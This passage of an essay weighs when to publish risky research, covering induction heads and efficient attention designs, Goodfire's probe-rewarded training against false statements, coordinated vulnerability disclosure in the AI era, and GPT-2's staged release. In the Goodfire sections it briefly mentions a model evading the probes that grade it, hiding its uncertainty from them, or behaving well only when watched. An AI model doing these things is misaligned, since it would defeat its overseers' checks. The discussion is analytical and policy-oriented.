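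Later that year, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), from the same Stanford group, found that these designs had not caught up after all. The researchers trained 17 models and used a more modern Transformer for comparison. The attention-free models still predicted text less well, and 82% of the gap came from their weaker recall of things mentioned earlier in the text. A Transformer with 70 million parameters recalled them better than a Hyena model 20 times its size. Earlier tests had been too easy because models had to recall only one item per sequence, always at the end, from a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues wrote a test in which models must recall many items at varying positions. Their hybrid models, which added a selective form of attention, closed 97.4% of the gap with the Transformer.

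### Should interpretability researchers have kept quiet?

H3 was one of the reasons Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their 2023 post on publishing interpretability research. They worried most that a better understanding of networks would suggest ideas for improving them, as it had with H3. Others in the debate noted that interpretability tools could also serve as a general debugger for models, and that a developer who knows which parts of a network matter could compress the rest to make it run faster. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-heads paper, mentioned using interpretability to assist RLHF, which he expected to help both alignment and capabilities. Another concern was that capability researchers may look to interpretability for ideas more often as models grow and trial and error becomes more expensive.

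Hobbhahn and Chan accepted that most past progress in AI capabilities had come from broad insights and trial and error, and that interpretability had caused very little of it. They were not reassured, since interpretability had not done much for alignment either, perhaps because it lagged too far behind the models people were building, and they expected it to become useful for both at once. They advised researchers to compare how easily a finding would advance alignment with how easily it would advance capabilities, to circulate findings with high capability potential among a few trusted people and organisations first, and to publish low-potential work widely.

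This advice is sensible, but induction heads show how hard it is to follow. The finding was as fundamental as anything in the field, so it belonged in the restricted group. Yet its practical use became visible only nine months later, when other people turned it into a test. They needed only the idea, so withholding code or data would have achieved nothing. Restricting the whole paper would have had a major downside, because Anthropic's publications on the inner workings of Transformers drew many researchers into interpretability, which Nanda considered a huge benefit. A critic who thought the publications had probably done harm replied that invitation-only workshops could recruit people with less risk.

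Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a network across organisations whose members would share interpretability results freely and promise not to use them to advance AI capabilities. He conceded that the field was not yet close to insights that would improve capabilities significantly, that it needed to grow, and that secrecy would slow its growth. He also thought it far more important for open capability research to go private. But he argued that if interpretability ever succeeds well enough to make AI safe, it will probably produce serious capability gains first, so researchers will have to close their work at some point before they succeed.

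This argument is hard to fault if one accepts that both kinds of usefulness grow together, but acting on it is difficult. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that people at different organisations had almost no secure way to share results, and wanted confidentiality agreements, even informal ones, in place before anyone needed them. A member who designs models at an AI company would also find it hard to keep a promise not to use an insight, since nobody can set aside what they know about why a design works. And secrecy may suit some kinds of interpretability much better than others. One reader compared interpretability tools to other software, which improves because thousands of people use it and complain about it. This reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if every developer could look inside their models and did so.

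Chan doubted that there was much to hide. Researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had lasted as models got bigger. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that, in the history of AI, general methods using more computing power tend to beat hand-built structure. The forum post that had brought H3 and Hyena to alignment researchers' attention also said that neither paper would speed up AI much, because designs of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art. But Chan did not conclude that researchers should publish everything, since the rare advance that does last could matter a great deal.

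### What happened to these designs by 2026

The forecast was right that leading developers would not adopt H3 and Hyena, but it was too confident about that type of architecture. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that handles texts of up to a million tokens. In Moonshot's overall comparison at launch, it trailed only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three-quarters of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of comparing all pairs of tokens, and the rest use full attention. Doubleword's *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* reports that recent models in Alibaba's Qwen family use a layer from the same line of designs.

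According to Kimi (2026), K3 gets about 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of computing power as its predecessor, K2. That figure reflects the new layer as well as changes to how layers connect, how active parameters are selected, and the training data. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's 2025 technical report, measures the layer's effect more directly. With the same training recipe, a hybrid using the new layer beat full attention on every task the team evaluated, needed up to 75% less memory for stored context, and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

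Recall tests influenced this work. Moonshot's team tested its layer on associative recall, and the layer solved the task on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, where a leading state-space design failed. Recall is also the main reason these models keep any full attention. *Gated KalmaNet* (2026) gives the weakness of state-space layers on recall tasks as background to hybrid designs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that changing the share of full-attention layers hardly affected general language modelling, but recall rose with that share. Most designs came close to or passed a pure Transformer's recall at three memory layers to one attention layer, the same ratio as in Kimi K3.

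The safety paper still deserves only a small part of the credit. Associative recall is much older than interpretability research on Transformers. Arora and colleagues trace the idea back to 1969, and Fu and colleagues took their version of the test from a 2016 paper on neural network memory. Olsson and colleagues contributed the simpler of the two tests and a reason to believe that this skill mattered to modern language models. The layer in Kimi K3 descends from linear attention, which other researchers had published before anyone described induction heads. H3 also borrowed from linear attention.

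Without the 2022 paper, researchers would still have seen that state-space models were worse at language and looked for the reason. A recall test was already in the literature, so they would probably have found the reason within months. Under the decision rule, the capability gain from efficient hybrids is large, but the part that came from safety research had a short rediscovery time. Publishing the induction-heads paper therefore looks right in hindsight, though Chan's argument gives the wrong reason for it, because this type of design did remain useful at larger scales.

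### Internal features as training rewards

Some researchers hoped that narrower projects would carry less risk. In the discussion of H3, one of them argued that open-ended exploration of networks mostly produces findings that help capability, because capability problems are easier and more people work on them. That researcher thought interpretability work should target something specific to alignment, such as a model's values. Others answered that exploration finds problems nobody knew to look for. Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, has since provided a test of the narrower approach.

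Its researchers, Prasad and colleagues, chose one fault, false statements, and used a model's internal activity to train against it. The training works as follows:

1. One probe marks the parts of an answer that make a factual claim, and another estimates the chance that each claim is false.
2. When that estimate is high, the model sees its own claim again and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
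3. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the response has dealt with the error. The reward for reinforcement learning is this estimate multiplied by scores for readability and relevance.

The probes that set the reward run on a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model being trained to evade them.

The 58% reduction in false claims also depends on running the probes while the finished model is in use. They monitor the text as the model writes and select the best of 32 candidate responses to each suspect claim, which is then added to the text. When corrections were kept out of the text, the reduction was 31%. The original model did about as well with no extra training when it had the detection probes and inserted its own corrections. The system caught only 56% of false claims, and of those it properly corrected 22% and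 retracted 36%. The reduction didn't come simply from making fewer claims, since the model made about 63 per answer, almost as many as before.

By most measures this is a safety gain without a general capability gain. The trained model's score changed by a point or less on nine of ten standard tests and fell by two points on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge. Any capability externality would come from the cheaper grading, which cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 with the larger model.

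That saving could extend beyond false statements to other tasks where no program can check the answer. Prasad and colleagues found that probes were better than the model at picking good corrections, by nearly 15 percentage points when choosing from 256 candidates. The model's internal activity contained information about quality that was missing from its answers when it was prompted to judge the corrections. If the same is true of other qualities, a developer could train for them with the same saving, and the team suggests flattery and long-winded code as next targets. So even when a project targets a narrow safety problem, other people can reuse its method for other purposes.

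### Goodfire's plan and the argument over it

*Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes Goodfire's plan to let developers see what a model is about to learn from each piece of training data and choose what to keep. In its example, a model trains on mathematics written in pirate slang and learns the mathematics without the slang. Goodfire expects the same techniques to improve alignment, help models learn faster from fewer examples, and bring a "dramatically better return to scale". The company says its goal is scientific discovery and denies that it wants to build superintelligence through self-improving AI.

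Critics suspected that Goodfire would sell these techniques to the largest AI companies. One reasoned that investors must expect more than $1.2 billion in future profits and that only training leading models could plausibly produce them. The most common objection to such a business is that training a model on signals from interpretability tools may make those tools less reliable for checking the finished model.

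Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that internal signals might help developers specify things they want that are hard to specify through behaviour alone, such as that a model not act well only because it knows someone is watching. He did not know whether the techniques would be good for safety on balance, and thought that was a reason to study them. He also thought even pure capability research in this area would probably teach him something useful about safety. This last point is a weak defence of publishing, because it is true of much capability research, including H3, and doesn't account for how large the capability gain might be.

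Nanda also thought that leading companies would not adopt the techniques soon, because altering their training systems would be too much trouble. Asked about the version in which a probe only supplies a reward, he conceded that it would be "fairly annoying rather than very annoying". Another participant estimated that the work would take a few days at most. Goodfire's method for reducing false statements uses this version, so the trouble of altering training systems would do little to delay its adoption.

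Nanda's argument about money is more useful to an author deciding whether to publish. He didn't believe Goodfire could earn much from the largest companies, because there are only about five of them and none would pay much more than it would cost to rediscover the work. He put the ceiling at about $25 million and thought the likely price was much lower. He thought smaller firms that fine-tune open models would be better customers. If he is right, the largest companies could soon have the method without Goodfire's paper, so publishing it mainly helps the smaller firms, which are in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

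For those firms, the safety benefit and the capability gain mostly come together. A firm that copies the published recipe gets a model that makes fewer false statements, at a price that makes the training worth doing. The monthly benefit of publishing, *b*, is then close to the monthly gain, *G*, and waiting achieves little. The case for publishing without delay would be weaker for a follow-up paper showing that the same cheap reward works for, say, planning or persuasion, since firms that copied that recipe would get a more capable model and no safety benefit.

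## Software vulnerabilities: private reports with a public deadline

Alignment researchers have mostly decided one paper at a time whether to publish a risky finding. People who look for software flaws face a similar decision far more often and have developed written rules for it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software ought to prevent, such as reading another user's files. The details help programmers repair the flaw, but they also help criminals exploit it. Many finders therefore report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after a fix or a deadline, a practice called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

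### From private report to publication

The finder sends a technical description, often with a short program that triggers the flaw, to the vendor, which may be a company or, for open-source software, a group of volunteer maintainers. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and releases a patch, which users install, sometimes weeks later. Then the finder publishes the details. Other programmers can use them to check that the patch works, to look for the same mistake elsewhere and to design software that is harder to attack.

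The best-known rules come from Project Zero, a team at Google that searches for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For over a decade before that, Google's researchers had let each vendor choose when to publish the details. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months under that policy, and some never came. A vendor that controls the date has little reason to hurry, because its customers don't know they are at risk. Meanwhile, the researchers saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws. The team therefore puts a publication date in its report to the vendor.

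Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to get a patch to users. The team published the details 30 days after the patch, to give people time to install it, or on day 90 if the vendor missed the deadline. A vendor that was nearly ready could ask for up to 14 more days, and the team then published on day 120. When attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90.

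In July 2025 the team began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor had received it, for which product, and when the deadline would expire. Tim Willis of Project Zero explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may have repaired its driver while the phone makers that use the chip have yet to put the repair into an update. With an early notice, the phone makers know to ask for it. The team held back all technical details, and Willis expected the notices to be of no use to attackers. Everybody already assumes that complicated software contains unknown flaws, so the news that a phone's media player has one gives attackers little help in finding it.

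In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when customers lose confidence in a competitor's product.

### Whether deadlines speed up patching

Project Zero's own records cover 1,927 flaws that vendors either fixed or let run past the deadline between February 2015, when the team introduced the grace period, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the grace period. The remaining 60 had no patch when the details came out. The team also compared reports about the same product over seven years and found that one vendor had become 40% faster. Another vendor had doubled the frequency of its security updates.

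Google was assessing its own rule, and the team chose which two improvements to mention. Nobody set up a comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, so vendors may have sped up for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledged that some vendors had prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others had found. Even so, 97% of flaws were fixed within 104 days, whereas fixes had often taken over six months, and deadlines are the most likely cause of much of the change.

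Vendors had good reason to believe the deadlines, because by the team's count Google had extended only 10 of 2,103. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that were made public 216 days after they were reported.

The team also argued that publishing an unpatched flaw does little harm. A typical report describes only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another flaw to use in its place. This argument was reasonable when building an attack took weeks of expert work, but it is weaker now that AI models can do much of that work.

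### The deadline in 2026

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero had replaced its 90+30 policy with a single deadline. The team now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

| Patch reaches users | Publication under 90+30 | Publication now | Publication from January 2028 |
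|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, with grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Not within 104 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

For now, the new rule is stricter with slow vendors and more lenient with fast ones. Both rules set the same publication date for a bug patched on day 60. A vendor that patches sooner now gets a longer delay before publication than under the old rule, although it can ask the team to publish early.

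Silvanovich gave three reasons for the change. AI models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo, the agreed period in which nobody publishes. They can also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the extra 30 days of secrecy protected almost nobody. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

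Vendors persuaded the team to shorten the deadline gradually. They warned that an abrupt cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, pull programmers away from more serious flaws reported by others, and lead some companies to give up on a deadline they were bound to miss. The schedule reflects those objections, but it still depends on vendors tripling their speed in about fourteen months.

### Anthropic's backlog

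Anthropic has published the largest record of what happens when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Since April 2026, it has used its models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws under Project Glasswing. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 to be real. The firms had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers, and Anthropic had reported another 3,225 directly, without the same check. These 5,087 reported flaws were in 680 projects. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%.

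Here "disclosed" means reported to the maintainers. The public can see the details of a much smaller number.

The shortage was already plain in May, when *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had sent them, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic noted that most of the 90-day disclosure periods had only just begun, and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

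Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in these numbers and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Coordinated disclosure makes this problem hard to avoid, because an embargo hides the details both from attackers and from anyone who wants to check the finder's claims. A company selling the model that found the flaws also gains from a high count.

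About five months into the programme, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed what Anthropic had made public and counted 202 fixed flaws among 26,153 findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). That comparison is too harsh on the maintainers, who had received only about a tenth of the findings. Other discrepancies were harder to excuse. Anthropic's headline figure for patches was 421, about twice the number in its detailed ledger. Where both ratings existed, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

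Later figures support some of this. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated one another. The outside firms judged 94% of checked findings real, but that share also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no need to fix. Even so, the number of known patches had risen by half since Garrity's count, so the programme was fixing real software.

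Anthropic also missed its own deadline. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), it said that some serious flaws had gone unpublished for more than 90 days, and gave the maintainers another 30. From January 2027, the deadline for new reports will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's reasons, which resemble Project Zero's, are that AI can help write fixes and that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws.

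Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic has kept a good deal of discretion. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending one project many reports. This is kinder to volunteers, but it also leaves room for the next deadline to slip as the last one did.

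### Embargoes that collapsed

Short deadlines don't help if the secret gets out within days. In late April 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported two flaws in Linux, together known as Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux machines. Kim also sent patches to a public developers' list, which is normal practice in that part of Linux. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that on 7 May he gave the full details to a private list of companies and projects that distribute Linux. The details were to stay secret until 12 May, but somebody else published a working attack on one of the flaws, also on 7 May. Kim then released everything while one flaw was still unpatched.

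iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* identifies the person responsible for the early disclosure as a developer named Trevor, who had found the flaw independently in a public code change, without using AI. Trevor had never heard of the embargo and pointed out that nobody can break an agreement they never made.

Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) noted in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that a second researcher had independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim. Kaufman then showed the public code change to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three immediately identified it as one. When he removed the description, one model rated it as certainly a security patch, one as probably and one as unlikely to be. He ran each test once and had no control group, so the result shows only that such checks are possible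 and inexpensive.

Duplicate reports had by then become routine. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to fix (greg k-h, 2026). In the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread, a developer counted about one duplicate a day and argued that if one person's language model can find a flaw, other people's models can too. OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of the overlap, since people were already publicly discussing a third of the nearly 1,000 security problems its model found in the kernel (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*).

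The Linux kernel's maintainers changed their rules accordingly. Their *security bugs* document tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the more exact procedure in place by December. The fix goes immediately to the public lists, where other programmers and automated systems can test it, while the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the flaw) goes only to the maintainers. For flaws that stay private, the usual limit is 7 days. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) pointed to maintainers of several internet name servers who also seemed to doubt that embargoes still work for flaws found with AI.

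One participant in the Linux kernel mailing list discussion objected that even if anybody could find a flaw, publishing it alerts people who would never have looked. This is a fair point about unskilled attackers, and withholding the reproducer partly addresses it. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, argued that AI had made flaws easy to find without making them equally easy to repair, and that shorter embargoes do not change that. Anthropic's 12% figure supports his argument.

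Independent discovery and leaks also end embargoes. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho, 2026) stresses that independent discovery has always broken embargoes but is a much greater risk now. In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, apparently sent several private Linux reports to a public mailing list accidentally, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations during an embargo because, in its experience, wider sharing led to leaks and slower patches.

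### Governments join in

In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates, decides which flaws are most urgent and passes them on through the existing federal disclosure platform. Finders can still report flaws as they did before. Gold Eagle may save maintainers from reading duplicate reports, but somebody still has to write the patches. The Department of War also conducts cyber operations and could have a use for an unpatched flaw.

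In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products since 11 September 2026 to report serious incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting to the authorities. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, lists successive deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. The reports go to officials, who can warn others and coordinate a response. Reporting doesn't oblige anyone to tell the public at that point.

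The same newsletter covers advice to vendors from agencies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan. Their recommendations include acknowledging a report within two or three working days and dropping contract terms that forbid researchers from ever publishing. As an estimate of the load, the newsletter cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 1,500 high or critical flaws disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

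### When there is no quick patch

A cryptographic scheme is much harder to repair than a program. If its mathematics is weak, experts must agree on a replacement, and then every product that uses the scheme must change. Under its new policy, Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for any repair that requires a new specification. Three cases from 2026 show how much the right choice depends on who already uses the scheme.

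HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a scheme reduced from 128 bits to 64 takes about 2⁶⁴ steps to break instead of 2¹²⁸. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with one researcher in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, PostQuantum.com reported. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user was at risk, and waiting would only have given people more time to adopt it.

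The lattice results of 30 November were more delicate, because governments have already standardised lattice-based schemes. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model, three of which support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Such running times grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, when *n* is 1,024, *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup> is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

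An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards, but expected the attack to improve. It advised everyone to keep replacing older cryptography with these standards. This advice mattered because readers who heard only that AI had broken some lattice problems might have stopped the replacement and left older, weaker systems in use. The panel's assessment also carries a November date, so its members had probably seen the papers in advance. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

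In the same week, US officials urged a faster move away from current cryptography because of unpublished discoveries. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to a December report in The Record. The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and disclosed very little beyond the discoveries' existence.

This is an extreme form of Project Zero's early notice, and probably a riskier one. New flaws in phone software are expected, but experts had searched for a weakness in widely used cryptography without finding one, so the announcement shows others that the search can succeed. It may prompt the kind of large AI search that Tao warned even a rumour could start. The officials accepted this risk because replacing the cryptography takes years and people have to start before they know the details. Meanwhile, outsiders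 cannot judge whether the urgency is justified. Schneier made the same complaint about Glasswing, but the stakes are higher here.

### Where the comparison with alignment fails

Coordinated disclosure works because the first person told is the one who can remove the danger. The hypothetical team from the first section, whose method halves false statements and makes fine-tuning 15% cheaper, has no such person to tell. If it told a large AI developer in confidence, the developer could make its models more honest, but it would also have a 15% saving that its competitors lacked. A report about a vendor's own software gives the vendor unwelcome work, whereas this report would give the developer an advantage that it would be happy to keep under embargo forever.

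No patch exists either, as the first section noted. The cryptography cases are closer than ordinary software, since the repair is a slow change in what everybody uses, but cryptographers still know what the replacement has to do. An alignment team would have to name some useful work to do during the delay. It might test whether a model trained this way learns to hide its uncertainty from the probes, or help a few developers adopt the truthfulness part first. If the team can't think of anything, the delay only postpones the capability gain, and its value depends on how much good a later date does.

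Without a patch, nothing brings the embargo to a natural end. In software the date puts pressure on the vendor. In alignment there is usually no vendor to press, so 90 days has no particular merit, and copying the number would be a mistake. The author's own estimate of rediscovery time is a better basis. Under the first section's simple rule, the embargo should last

*T* − *B*/*G*

months. With *T* at 24 months and *B*/*G* at 8, that is 16 months. If AI agents cut the rediscovery time to 12 months, the embargo drops to 4, so halving *T* removes three-quarters of the delay. Project Zero is moving in the same direction for the same reason, though without a formula.

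Rediscovery also does a different kind of damage in the two fields. If a criminal finds a software flaw that its first finder is keeping quiet, secrecy has made things worse, because users are under attack and don't know to defend themselves. If a rival company finds the 15% saving for itself, the secret loses some of its value, but the team's silence hasn't left anyone defenceless. The main argument for very short software deadlines therefore doesn't apply to alignment results that also make AI more capable. In both fields, though, it isn't worth sacrificing much to keep a secret that other people are about to find.

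It is harder to predict how soon that will happen in alignment. Every security group can run its models on the same public Linux code, and duplicate reports arrive daily. There is no equivalent place to look for a new training method, and a rival needs the right question, some experiments and the computing power to run them. The kernel developer's inference still applies to some extent. If the invented team's AI agent suggested the method after an afternoon's work, the team should expect other agents to suggest it too, and should shorten *T*.

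Software's experience with partial publication is also discouraging. Kernel maintainers publish the fix and keep the reproducer private, which resembles publishing the drop in false statements without the code or the saving. But Trevor and Kaufman's three models needed only the fix. A skilled reader of the team's paper would see that the method rewards low internal uncertainty, and could measure the saving by trying it. Holding back the code would mainly slow weaker groups, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests.

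### What an alignment author can borrow

A private report needs a named recipient with a duty to reply. For an alignment result, the recipient should be able to use the safety part or judge the danger, and should not train models that compete on capability. A government testing institute might qualify, or a small panel like the one that reviewed the lattice papers. AI companies mostly don't qualify, because they train competing models. Software disclosure never fully solved this conflict of interest either, as Schneier's remark about Google shows, but there the competitor was usually the one who found the flaw, and the vendor could still fix it. One or two recipients are enough, and each additional reader could leak the result.

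If several safety groups reported to the same recipient, they would also get data on rediscovery, which they badly lack. Security teams got this data by counting duplicate reports. A recipient that received the same idea three times in a year could tell each author that *T* was a matter of months. Alignment authors now have to guess, as Christiano and Habryka were still doing six years after the RLHF paper.

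The author should also set a date before sending the report and write down what will happen then. The invented team could commit to publishing after 16 months unless the recipient gives a specific reason to wait. Anthropic's overdue flaws suggest that a deadline with many exceptions tends to slip, even when the organisation means to keep it. The temptation to delay is greater in alignment, because nobody outside is waiting for the details. Rediscovery estimates change quickly, so the team should recalculate the date every few months and be readier to shorten the delay than to extend it. It should also refuse any agreement that would stop it from ever publishing, as the government agencies advise for software.

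Early notice needs more care for alignment results than for software vulnerabilities. Project Zero names the vendor and the product, but an equally specific notice about an alignment result, such as "a cheaper way to fine-tune using a model's uncertainty", would give away most of the finding. The team could instead announce that it is withholding one result from its work on truthfulness, and say who has seen the result and when it will next decide whether to publish. Readers would then know that the published work is incomplete, and anyone who believes the delay is harmful would know whom to complain to. Even this notice gives a slight hint, so the team might leave out the subject if few groups work on it.

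Anthropic's ledger shows how to add proof without revealing more detail. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full written description. Anyone who later receives the description can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. The invented team could do the same with its complete draft. If another group published the method first, the team could show that it already had it, which removes one of the main personal reasons to rush into print. The draft must be long and specific, because a rival could test guesses against the hash of a short sentence. The team should post the hash somewhere that records the time independently. The commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so they wouldn't settle a dispute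 about who was first on their own.

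## Staged release of models, from GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

A company releasing a new AI model faces the same difficulty as an alignment researcher publishing a result, because no patch can protect society beforehand. Since 2019 several companies have tried *staged release*, making a model available in steps, by model size or by group of users, while watching its effects. The best-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media.

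### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It published a paper on the method straight away, but released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) one size at a time.

| 2019 | Parameters in the released model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social effects |
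| November | 1.5 billion | Code for detecting GPT-2's text |

Larger models wrote more reliably, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each size what to expect from the next. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI made agreements with four academic partners between releases. Some received a larger model on non-commercial terms, and others could only request text from one through a secure connection. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, so OpenAI published a template to save others the work.

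OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, and this had declined by mid-May. The people involved understood little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they were building anything. These findings are reassuring about amateurs, but not about state agencies and serious criminals, who don't plan on public forums. The evidence is also limited because only the weaker models were available for most of this period.

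Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people found news stories written by GPT-2 credible. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, let it write the rest, and picked the most readable results. Readers found the stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the real article. In a second study, in which software chose the stories, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters again made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away.

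This finding was probably the most useful for OpenAI's decision, because it concerned the harm one more release would add. By August anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model, and the largest model offered a propagandist only a little more.

Detectors could identify much of GPT-2's text, but not reliably enough to be used alone. A simple program that counted words and word pairs could tell GPT-2's text from human text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, when guessing would give 50%. A detector built on another language model reached about 95% for the largest. Even at that rate, if 10 posts in 1,000 are machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, it will catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 human-written posts. Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2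 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it soon produced text consistent with each ideology, most of which an existing detector missed.

Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on a small model's, but less well the other way round. Anyone building a detector therefore needed text from the largest model before its release. OpenAI had provided this in May, while it was still holding back the two largest models. The sample text was much more useful for spotting machine-written posts than for producing them, so releasing it was an easy way to favour defenders.

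### The students who rebuilt it

While OpenAI was holding back the full GPT-2 model, students rebuilt it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. This was six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and about three months before it released the full model.

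OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2's weights but published the paper on the first day, so anyone could read how the model worked and that it was worth building. Six months is therefore how long replication took people who already had the paper and lacked only the finished model. Without the paper, they would presumably have taken longer. By November OpenAI accepted that withholding the weights could not stop a motivated group from replicating them.

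The delay affected people who could run a finished model but not train one. Solaiman and colleagues expected staging to work mainly on attackers with low or middling skill, which seems right. It is impossible to tell whether staging prevented any harm, because the misuse OpenAI feared did not visibly follow even after the weights were released. The nine-month delay allowed research that OpenAI could not have done beforehand, but it also made everyone with a legitimate use for the larger models wait.

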